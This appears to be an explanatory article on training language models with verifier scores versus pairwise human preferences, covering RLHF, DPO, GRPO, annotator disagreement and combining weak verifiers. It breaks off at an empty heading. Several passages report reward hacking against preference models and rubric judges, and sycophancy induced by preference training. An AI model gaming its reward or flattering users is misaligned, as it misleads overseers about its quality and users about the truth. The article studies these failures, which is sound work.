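# Training language models on verifier rankings instead of pairwise human preferences

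## Two ways to score a model's answers

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This makes it fluent but not reliably helpful or correct, so developers train it further, in a stage called post-training. Most post-training methods need some signal of which answers are good. The best-known signal comes from people, who read two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. Another comes from verifiers, which are programs or models that score a single answer for correctness or for meeting stated criteria. In training, verifier scores can replace the usual human comparisons. Developers can also use verifiers after training, by sampling many answers from the finished model and showing the user only the one that scores highest.

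An example shows how the two signals differ. Someone asks a language model how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 2:40 and arrives at 5:10 the same afternoon. The model that writes the answers is called the generator (or the policy, in papers on reinforcement learning). It picks its words partly at random, so four attempts give four different answers. Answer A shows the subtraction and ends with 2 hours 30 minutes. Answer B is only "2 hours 30 minutes". Answer C has neatly written steps but contains a mistake, and ends with 2 hours 50 minutes. Answer D is only "3 hours 30 minutes".

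A verifier that has the correct answer gives A and B a score of 1, and C and D a score of 0. Reranking, or best-of-N, keeps the highest-scoring of N sampled answers, so here it would return either A or B, which are tied. A person comparing A with B will probably prefer A because it shows the working, a difference that the verifier's scores don't capture. A person comparing C with D also has to choose, and will probably pick C, but the recorded preference doesn't show that both answers are wrong. A pairwise preference only ranks one answer against another, whereas a verifier scores each answer on its own, though only on the things it checks.

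### Kinds of verifier

The simplest verifier is an exact-answer rule. A short program finds the final answer in the generator's text and compares it with the known correct one. The program has to know where to look, so DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, required its model to put the final answer to certain maths problems in a marked box (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Rules take almost no compute and give the same verdict every time, but they are literal. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) points out that a rule can miss that "2 hours" and "120 minutes" mean the same thing. A generator that answered the train question with "150 minutes" could lose its point for the same reason.

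Unit tests can check code that a model writes. Each test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one, and a set of tests can yield a single pass or fail. Small programs can also check whether an answer follows a formatting instruction or stays within a word limit.

For many questions, a program can't recognise a correct answer, so a model has to do the scoring. A trained scorer is a language model trained on labelled examples to output the probability that an answer is correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built an early one and used it to pick the best of 100 attempts at each problem. Their labels depended only on the final number, so a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning counted as correct. Other trained scorers, called process reward models, score each reasoning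 step separately.

A prompted judge needs no training. The developer instructs an existing language model to rate an answer, for instance from 1 to 10, and sometimes supplies a reference answer for comparison. The rating is easy to obtain, but a single score for overall quality depends on how the model interprets quality.

A rubric judge has less of that freedom. For each prompt, a person or, more often, another language model writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that an answer either meets or does not. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics of 7 to 20 items for questions in medicine and science. In one of its methods, a judge model checks each criterion separately, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might have three criteria: the answer urges emergency care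 (weight 1.0), lists the warning signs (0.7) and avoids jargon (0.3). An answer that meets the first and last scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. Some rubrics also include faults to avoid. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) defines a score in which these faults have negative weights and an answer gains credit for avoiding them.

These types combine easily. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a single rubric can include some criteria that a program checks, such as whether the response gives a particular option letter, and others that need a language model, such as whether it conveys a reference's meaning in different words. Gunjal and colleagues observe that an exact-answer rule is itself a rubric with a single criterion. This is formally true, but the two kinds of check differ in practice. A language model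 that decides whether an answer "lists the warning signs" can fail in far more ways than a program that compares two numbers, whose few failures are foreseeable.

Verifiers and models of human preference also overlap. A preference reward model is a language model that learns from pairwise preferences but gives each answer its own score, so a developer can use it to rerank answers just as with a verifier. *Search, Verify and Feedback* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts it as one kind of verifier. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes hybrid models that learn from pairs in which one answer is correct and the other incorrect, so the comparison records which answer is correct. A model can also judge the comparisons in place of a person. For its R1 model, DeepSeek-AI assembled 66,000 preference pairs by asking an earlier DeepSeek model which answer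 was better, four times per pair and with the order of the two answers randomised (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). It seems most useful to separate the two families by whether the label behind the score is a verdict on one answer or a choice between two.

### Training on comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest form of post-training and uses neither signal directly. The developer supplies prompts with good answers and adjusts the generator to make each word of those answers more probable. The generator learns to imitate the good answers, but the data contains no answers marked as bad.

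Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds human comparisons between answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the standard three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning. They then ranked four to nine sampled answers to each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into all its possible pairs (6 for four answers, 36 for nine) and trained a preference reward model on them. In the last step, the generator wrote new answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the generator to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step used no human labels because the scores came from the reward model.

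Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each answer a hidden score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every answer's score would not change the probabilities. A score of 3 from a preference reward model therefore has no meaning on its own, whereas a score of 1 from an exact-answer rule means the answer matched.

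Reinforcement learning on such a score needs a brake, because the reward model is accurate only for answers of roughly the kind it learned from. RLHF supplies one by maximising

average reward − β × KL divergence.

The KL divergence measures how far the trained generator's distribution of answers has moved from the starting one, in nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The constant β sets how heavily training penalizes this movement.

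Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution: the best generator takes the starting generator's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Read backwards, this expresses the reward of an answer through the generator itself, as β times the logarithm of the ratio between its new and its starting probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That last term is very hard to compute, but it is the same for both answers in a pair, and in the Bradley-Terry formula it cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly on the stored pairs:

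loss = −log σ(β × [log(new/old probability of the preferred answer) − log(new/old probability of the rejected answer)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less so, and the push is stronger on pairs that the generator currently has in the wrong order. No new answers have to come from the generator during training. The formula is also indifferent to who or what made the choice.

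### Training on verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with a function that checks answers. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Tulu 3* gave a correct answer 10 points and any other answer 0, on roughly 30,000 prompts: school maths problems, harder competition problems, and instructions with constraints that a program could check. No person judged the answers during this training, though every maths problem needed a known solution. *Tulu 3* also used preferences, training the model with DPO before applying RLVR.

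The term's scope is not quite settled. *What is RLVR?*, Kyars's preface to a reference book on the method, includes executable feedback, formal validation and "other reliable forms of verification". A judge model that scores answers against a rubric may or may not qualify. *Autorubric* (2026) distinguishes rubric rewards from verifiable ones by calling them interpretable but not deterministically verifiable. Most of the difficulty in training on verifier scores arises with rewards that can't be verified deterministically.

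### Group relative policy optimisation

Much of this work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, to turn scores into updates. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), compares each answer's reward with the reward predicted by a second model, the value model. The value model is typically about as large as the generator, and it is hard to train when the reward arrives only at the end of an answer. GRPO drops the value model and compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same prompt.

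The generator writes a group of answers to one prompt, 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*, and a scorer gives each a reward. To compute an answer's advantage, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes every token (word or piece of a word) more probable in answers with a positive advantage and less probable in answers with a negative one. The larger the advantage in either direction, the stronger this effect. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can improve the training objective by changing a token's probability, and a KL penalty discourages drift from a reference version of the generator.

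With rewards of 0 and 1 the arithmetic becomes very simple, as Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows. Let q be the share of the group that earned the reward. The average is then q and the standard deviation sqrt(q(1−q)), so a rewarded answer has an advantage of sqrt((1−q)/q) and an unrewarded one −sqrt(q/(1−q)). For a group of eight:

| Rewarded answers out of 8 | Advantage if rewarded | Advantage if not |
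|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

When only one of eight answers to a hard prompt succeeds, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets a small negative one. When six of eight succeed, each success gets only 0.58, and each of the two failures gets a negative advantage of larger magnitude. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes only the KL penalty.

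GRPO's normalization removes the scale of the reward, so 10 points for a correct answer would train a generator exactly as 1 point does. It can also magnify small differences in score. If a rubric judge gives four answers 0.80 and the other four 0.85, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four answers had failed outright and four had succeeded, whether the gap of 0.05 reflects quality or arbitrary scoring. Verifier mistakes are magnified too. If the only rewarded answer in a group of eight is a wrong one that the verifier accepted, that answer receives an advantage of +2.65.

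GRPO can also use scores from any source. *DeepSeekMath* used it with a trained reward model, *DeepSeek-R1* with rules, and Gunjal and colleagues with rubrics. Replacing a preference reward model with a verifier therefore requires little change to the training setup, and a developer can use both at once. For R1, DeepSeek-AI used rules to reward maths, code and logic, and a preference reward model to reward general helpfulness. It used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. The company found that using it for longer could lead to reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

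That experience is a reason to look for something better than a preference score, but it does not show that a verifier would be better. Reranking is a fairly easy job for a verifier because the generator does not change in response to the scores. In training, each update moves the generator towards answers the verifier scores highly, and that score is only a proxy for the quality its designers wanted. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a generator against a weak rubric judge, that judge's scores rose sharply, while scores from a panel of three stronger models showed much less improvement and then none. Can verifier scores built for picking answers replace human comparisons as the training signal, and what goes wrong if they do?

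## What pairwise human preferences record and where they go wrong

Human comparisons, the signal that verifier scores would replace, have faults of their own. Collecting more data reduces some of these faults but not others.

### How developers collect comparisons

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early procedure at the AI company Anthropic. A crowdworker typed a message to a model, read two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one. The chat then continued from that reply, so a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Workers also marked how strong each preference was. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

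In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used a slower procedure to compare summaries of Reddit posts. Before reading a post, labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading it. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.

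Human preference data is expensive and becomes less useful over time. Lambert describes a small contract as costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and expects the buyer to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. The answers being compared should also come from the model in training or a closely related one, because preferences about another model's answers are less useful.

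Annotators are asked to compare answers because telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than writing a good one, as Lambert notes, and because comparisons, unlike scores, don't require annotators to share a scale. One person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5, even if both would pick the same answer from a pair. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers scored single answers, and each worker's scores agreed only weakly with the average of the others' (an alpha of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

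The case for pairs is not conclusive, though. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected scores from 1 to 5 because earlier research had found that annotators agreed most when they saw several outputs together and scored each one. The benefit of pairs may come partly from seeing answers side by side. Choices and scores can also contradict each other. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite a 1971 study in which people chose A over B but gave B the higher number.

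### How often annotators agree

Two people who choose at random agree on half of all pairs, so the baseline for pairwise agreement is 50%. With more options the baseline is lower. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time when picking the best of four texts, where guessing would give 25%.

Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. On one subset of the data, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (± 2 points, one standard error), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (± 4). Across the training data, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest.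 When researchers discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the labelers who produced the training data for the InstructGPT models agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and that a separate group of labelers agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. Bai and colleagues selected workers for the quality of their writing rather than for agreement, and found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time.

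More recent figures are similar. In *RMB* (2024), annotators agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons. *HREF* (2024) collected four judgements per pair and found an average agreement of 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house annotators with outside ones on 209 pairs and allowed ties. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. In the remaining quarter, one group preferred a response and the other called a tie.

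*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has the newest measurement of how often people agree with themselves. Ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, with a standard error of at least 5 points, and all the answers came from a study of how models use remembered information about a user. Still, these people contradicted themselves about as often as annotators elsewhere contradict each other.

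### Errors that average out

Some of this inconsistency is random, and random error is the easiest kind to deal with. Suppose that a share p of careful judgements would favour answer A over answer B. Suppose also that a slip reverses each recorded choice with probability e, whichever answer it favours. A recorded vote for A is then either a correct record of a judgement for A or a reversed record of a judgement for B:

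observed rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p(1 − 2e) + e.

If p is 0.80 and e is 0.25, the observed rate is 0.80 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.65. A preference reward model turns this rate into a gap between two scores. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, write the conversion out by inverting the Bradley-Terry formula: the gap is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The true gap of 1.39 therefore shrinks to 0.62. The same error rate affects other pairs as follows:

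| True rate for A | Observed rate (e = 0.25) | True score gap | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 | 1.39 | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 0.725 | 2.94 | 0.97 |

The better answer still wins in every row. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula shows why. The observed lead over an even split is the true lead multiplied by (1 − 2e), which is positive whenever e is below one half. A smaller lead takes more votes to detect. When the better answer wins at a rate of 0.80, about 7 votes put the expected result two standard errors from a tie. At 0.65, it takes about 40.

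Developers rarely collect 40 votes on one pair, but a reward model can pool evidence from many similar pairs. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected a single label per pair so that they could cover more pairs. Where they had three, taking the majority raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Leaving out low-confidence labels did not make the reward model more accurate, and neither did leaving out less reliable workers, as one would expect if the noisy labels were still right more often than not.

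More data restores the order of the answers but not the size of the gap, which settles at 0.62 rather than 1.39. Reranking is unaffected because it only needs the order, but in RLHF the smaller gap has less weight relative to the KL penalty. A noise-robust loss can correct for this by fitting the recorded choices with e + (1 − 2e) × σ(r(A) − r(B)) instead of σ(r(A) − r(B)). If the value of e is correct, the learned gap returns to 1.39.

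However, this correction assumes one known error rate for all pairs, and people are less consistent on close calls. Changing the loss has not reliably helped in practice either. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter model, and every variant with a modified loss had a lower average score than the original. Not all of those losses targeted label noise, and the researchers limit the finding to that series of models.

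### Errors that do not average out

A bias that annotators share shifts the recorded score gap. Suppose a cautious, correct answer deserves a score 0.5 higher than a confident, wrong one, but annotators add 1.0 for confidence. The recorded gap is then −0.5, and the wrong answer wins 62% of comparisons. Collecting more comparisons would make the 62% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the bias.

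Hosking and colleagues tested for this kind of bias. They gave several models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowdworkers then checked the answers for errors, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 themselves. Leaving out answers that refused the request, the rates of factual error were:

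| Instruction on tone | Crowdworkers reported an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers had the most factual errors of the three groups, but crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in them. The researchers were not neutral judges of their own hypothesis, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. But the difference in length doesn't explain why crowdworkers reported more errors in the cautious answers, which had fewer.

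Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores, at 0.68. The direction of causation is uncertain, since good answers may simply sound more assured. In a separate experiment, the researchers estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other type of error, and that factual errors lowered it much less. Training on such scores would therefore give a model a weaker incentive to be accurate than to answer reasonable requests.

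Bai and colleagues told their workers that "lying isn't helpful", but the workers often preferred replies with links that didn't work. Hosking and colleagues found that annotators also liked longer answers, until the answers became repetitive. Stiennon and colleagues calculated that length explained about a third of the improvement that human feedback gave their larger model over supervised training.

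Annotators can also favour sycophantic answers, which flatter them or agree with their stated beliefs. Hosking and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that optimising a model for preferences can sacrifice truthfulness for sycophancy. Lambert considers sycophancy harder for developers to detect and correct than a preference for long or heavily formatted answers.

Annotators' inconsistency can bias ratings in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues studied a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Errors equally likely to raise or lower a rating would not have produced that difference. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. These were ratings rather than pairwise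 choices, and the researchers leave open whether filtering the annotators would produce a better reward model.

### Disagreement that is not error

An agreement rate can't show whether people who disagreed made mistakes or wanted different things. Suppose 80% of people prefer one response in a pair, 20% prefer the other, and nobody makes a mistake. Two randomly chosen people will then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. They would also agree 68% of the time if everyone preferred the same response but each person independently picked the other one by mistake 20% of the time.

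Asking people to rate the same thing again helps show whether they have a settled opinion, because a settled opinion should produce the same rating each time. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at 44 cases in which an annotator had given an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 of these cases there was nothing to have a preference about. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

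In another 14 cases, they thought the annotator had probably formed a view on the spot. One person gave 87, and later 54, to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Neither score seems like a mistake, but they don't reflect a stable preference for a model to learn.

Some disagreement between annotators is stable. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and each can apply that reading consistently for months. People can also weigh the same qualities differently. *Safe RLHF* (2023) found 61.65% agreement when crowdworkers gave a single overall verdict, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. Some of the disagreement over the single verdict seems to have come from workers weighing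 helpfulness and safety differently.

How much annotators agree also depends on the pair. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) contrasts two summaries of a post about a road trip, on which annotators split 11 to 11, with another pair on which they were unanimous. Collecting more labels will not identify a "right" winner for the first pair. If the split were 60 to 40, more labels would establish which summary most annotators preferred, and a reward model with one score per answer would favour that summary for every user.

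Reward model scores also track human scores less closely on answers people disagree about. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared the two on 500 examples. For one large reward model, the correlation was 0.246 on the full set and 0.108 on the 325 examples where people disagreed most.

*Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) estimated noise separately from differences in values in reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. It modelled how reviewers turn scores for qualities such as soundness into an overall judgement. A GPT model was nearly a quarter as noisy as the human reviewers but weighed the qualities somewhat differently, so a more consistent judge is not necessarily more representative.

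### The case for preferences, and attempts to improve them

The main argument for human comparisons is that they cover qualities nobody has written down. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most valuable where people have intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". A reader can tell that a condolence letter sounds cold without being able to state the rule it breaks. A verifier with a rubric scores only what the rubric's author thought to include, and it also makes errors.

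This breadth also lets in biases. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture based on Lambert's RLHF Book, says a reward model compresses tone, format, length and taste into one number, along with the annotator's culture and the interface they used. Still, much of what preferences record is useful. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, six of ten types of error lowered overall scores, and the other four were too rare to say much about. InstructGPT's reward models also generalized well to new labelers, predicting their choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they had learned from.

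Careful curation can improve the data further. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. People first checked a small set under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine to check factual claims and have a language model run any code before judging it. The team then trained a reward model, found the checked pairs it got wrong and retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Several language models voted on the retrieved pairs, using human-labelled examples as a guide. Eight rounds of this yielded about a million pairs. Reward models from this first stage then helped decide which of the remaining tens of millions of pairs to keep and which to relabel, with no further human work.

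One of the resulting reward models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for an earlier open model with 70 billion. It scored 70.6% on the benchmark built from real human preferences. People agree with each other at a similar rate, though on different data, so there may be little room left for improvement on that benchmark. The gains also don't come entirely from preferences, because an annotator who must have the code run before choosing is doing part of a verifier's job.

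Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, trained a reward model without human labels. They split passages of mathematical web text in two and treated the true continuation of each opening as the preferred answer and the continuations of the other passages in the same batch as rejected answers. A batch of 32 passages therefore gave 32 × 31 = 992 pairs. They trained the reward model on these pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, plus a penalty to keep its scores from growing too large.

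Training on 11 million tokens of this text raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models pick the better answer, by up to 7.7 points on average and 16.1 points in maths. Accuracy also rose by 5.4 points on safety questions, although the text was not about safety. The best of these models scored 57.0 overall, well below the 78.2 scored by Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model.

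Fan and colleagues then used that model as the reward for training a small generator with GRPO. The generator's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems rose from 26.8% to 42.0%, compared with 41.9% and 43.9% using two reward models from Liu and colleagues. But the generator also reached 39.9% with a control reward model that had never trained on the web text, so most of this gain did not depend on what the reward model had learned from the text.

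## Combining several verifiers into one score

No single verifier, whether a reward model or a prompted judge, is reliable on every kind of question. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) tried 33 verifiers and found that their success at picking a correct answer differed by as much as 37.5 percentage points. A developer rarely knows in advance which verifier will do well on new questions, so one option is to run several and combine their scores.

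How much a better score could help depends on the generator. Pass@K is the share of questions for which at least one of K sampled answers is correct. A perfect verifier would reach this accuracy, because it would always pick a correct answer if there were one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues define the generation-verification gap as Pass@K minus the share of questions for which the real verifier picks a correct answer. If a generator's samples include a correct answer to 92 of 100 questions, and the verifier picks a correct one for 70, the gap is 22 percentage points.

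### Averages, votes and learned weights

The simplest combined score is a plain average. The scores need a common scale first, because one reward model's scores may range from −12 to 8 while a judge outputs only 0 or 1. This is often done by subtracting each verifier's lowest score and dividing by the difference between its highest and lowest, which puts all scores between 0 and 1. A plain average gives the worst verifier as much weight as the best.

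In a majority vote, each verifier accepts or rejects an answer, and the larger side wins. This also gives every verifier equal weight. A different method, called the majority answer below, uses no verifier and picks the final answer that appears most often among the generator's samples.

With some labelled answers, a developer can give better verifiers more weight. The developer can keep only the verifier that was most accurate on the labelled set, or use logistic regression to fit a weight for each verifier so that the weighted sum predicts correctness as well as possible. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (Zhang, Jones and colleagues, 2026) points out that both methods can go wrong when the labelled set is small, because a mediocre verifier can look excellent on ten examples. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that weights fitted with every label available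 beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points, but accuracy fell by about 20% on average when only 1% of the labels were available.

### Weighting votes by reliability

If a developer knows how often each verifier accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, the weights follow from probability theory. Suppose that 30% of a generator's answers are correct, and that three verifiers behave like this:

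| Verifier | Accepts correct answers | Accepts wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% |
| B | 80% | 20% |
| C | 60% | 50% |

For one particular answer, A and C vote to accept and B votes to reject, so a majority vote accepts it. A correct answer would receive these three votes with probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.108, and a wrong answer with probability 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.120. Wrong answers are also more common to begin with. The probability that this answer is correct is therefore

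(0.3 × 0.108) / (0.3 × 0.108 + 0.7 × 0.120) = 0.28.

This is the posterior probability that the answer is correct, given the votes. The prior, before the votes, was 0.3. The answer won the majority vote but is probably wrong.

The same calculation can be written as a weighted vote. The prior odds are 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.43. A's acceptance multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3 = 3, B's rejection by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and C's acceptance by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The result is 0.39, which is again a probability of 0.28. C's vote barely matters because C accepts correct and wrong answers at similar rates. A majority vote accepts an answer in four cases:

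| Verifiers that accept | Posterior |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.86 |
| A and B | 0.80 |
| A and C | 0.28 |
| B and C | 0.23 |

Only the answers that both A and B accept are more likely to be correct than wrong.

Multiplying the rates assumes that the verifiers' votes are conditionally independent. Among correct answers, one verifier's vote must carry no information about another's, and the same must hold among wrong answers.

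### Estimating reliability without labels

A developer would normally need labelled answers to learn the acceptance rates in this example. Weak supervision, a set of statistical methods for combining unreliable labels, can estimate these rates from the verifiers' votes alone. Verifiers that can tell correct answers from wrong ones agree with each other more often than they would by chance, and the amount of extra agreement depends on how good they are.

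In the example, A accepts 48% of all answers and B accepts 38%. If their votes were unrelated, both would accept 0.48 × 0.38 = 18.2% of answers. They actually both accept 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 25.8%. Under conditional independence, the excess of 7.6 points has a simple formula:

excess = π(1 − π) × d(A) × d(B),

where π is the share of answers that are correct and d is the gap between a verifier's two acceptance rates. Dividing the excess by π(1 − π), which is 0.21, gives d(A) × d(B) = 0.36. The votes of the other two pairs give d(A) × d(C) = 0.06 and d(B) × d(C) = 0.06. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves d(A)² = 0.36, so d(A) is 0.6. Since A accepts 48% of answers overall, its two rates must be 0.9 and 0.3.

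This calculation used labels only to find π. It also has a second solution, in which d(A) is −0.6 and the values of d for the other two verifiers change sign too. Ruling out that solution requires assuming that most of the verifiers are better than chance.

### Weaver

Saad-Falcon and colleagues built a method called Weaver on this idea. Weaver first rescales each verifier's scores to run from 0 to 1, then uses a cut-off to turn them into votes. Judges that answer yes or no already produce votes. Weaver uses labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate π and help set the cut-offs, so it still needs some labels.

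Votes are cruder than scores. When the researchers trained logistic regression on labelled data, it did 2.9 to 6.4 points better with raw scores than with votes. But the estimation method requires votes, and a score of 0.8 can mean different things from different verifiers.

Weaver then drops verifiers whose votes carry little information. If between 20% and 80% of the answers are correct, it removes any verifier whose acceptance rate lies outside that range. If fewer than 20% are correct, it removes only verifiers that accept more than 80% of answers, and if more than 80% are correct, it removes only those that accept fewer than 20%. In one test, dropping verifiers at both extremes raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%. But when Zhang and colleagues used Weaver to combine small programs that checked room layouts and poster designs, it failed until they also filtered the programs by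 their performance on about ten labelled examples.

Next, Weaver estimates the acceptance rates of the remaining verifiers. If all 33 remained, there would be 528 pairs, far more than the calculation needs, and real votes never fit the formula exactly. Weaver therefore searches for the rates that best reproduce how often each verifier accepts and how often each pair votes the same way. It then computes the posterior for every answer and picks the answer with the highest one.

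In the main experiment, Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 70B Instruct wrote 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks covering maths, science and college-level subjects. On average, the first answer was correct 68.4% of the time and the most common answer 72.2%. Choosing answers by their average score from ten reward models gave 69.1%, while Weaver reached 87.7%. A perfect verifier would have reached 91.9%, so the generation-verification gap was 23.5 points for the first answer and 4.2 points for Weaver.

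These figures make weighting look more valuable than it was. The ten reward models were the highest-ranked on the public leaderboard RewardBench, whereas Weaver could use all 33 verifiers, including the prompted judges. In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison on the same data, adding a plain average of all the verifiers and their own method, also called FUSE, which uses no labels. The table shows averages over the same four benchmarks, with the rerun averages calculated from the accuracy on each benchmark.

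| Method | Original, 70B generator | Rerun, 70B generator | Rerun, 8B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% | 68.4% | 47.2% |
| Majority answer | 72.2% | 72.1% | 57.3% |
| Plain average, ten reward models | 69.1% | – | – |
| Plain average, all verifiers | – | 83.0% | 65.5% |
| Best single verifier, chosen with labels | – | 80.1% | 68.7% |
| Logistic regression, 5% of questions labelled | – | 87.6% | 67.4% |
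| Weaver | 87.7% | 86.2% | 68.7% |
| FUSE | – | 86.3% | 69.8% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% | 91.9% | 97.4% |

With the larger generator, Weaver's lead over a plain average shrinks from 18.6 points to 3.2 when both can use all the verifiers. Most of the original difference therefore came from which verifiers were in the pool. This is consistent with a comparison in the original paper, where Weaver beat plain averages of either the five best verifiers or all of them by 2.4 to 10.1 points. Weaver's average is lower in the rerun because Lee and colleagues obtained 66.4% on the GPQA science questions instead of the published 72.1%. They report that they found several typos in the original tables through the replication code.

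The smaller generator leaves much more room for improvement. Its 100 answers to a question nearly always include a correct one, but no method in the rerun selected a correct one for more than about 70% of questions. Its correct answers are rarer, so verifiers have more wrong answers to accept by mistake. The verifier pool was also weaker, with no prompted judges.

### When verifiers make the same mistakes

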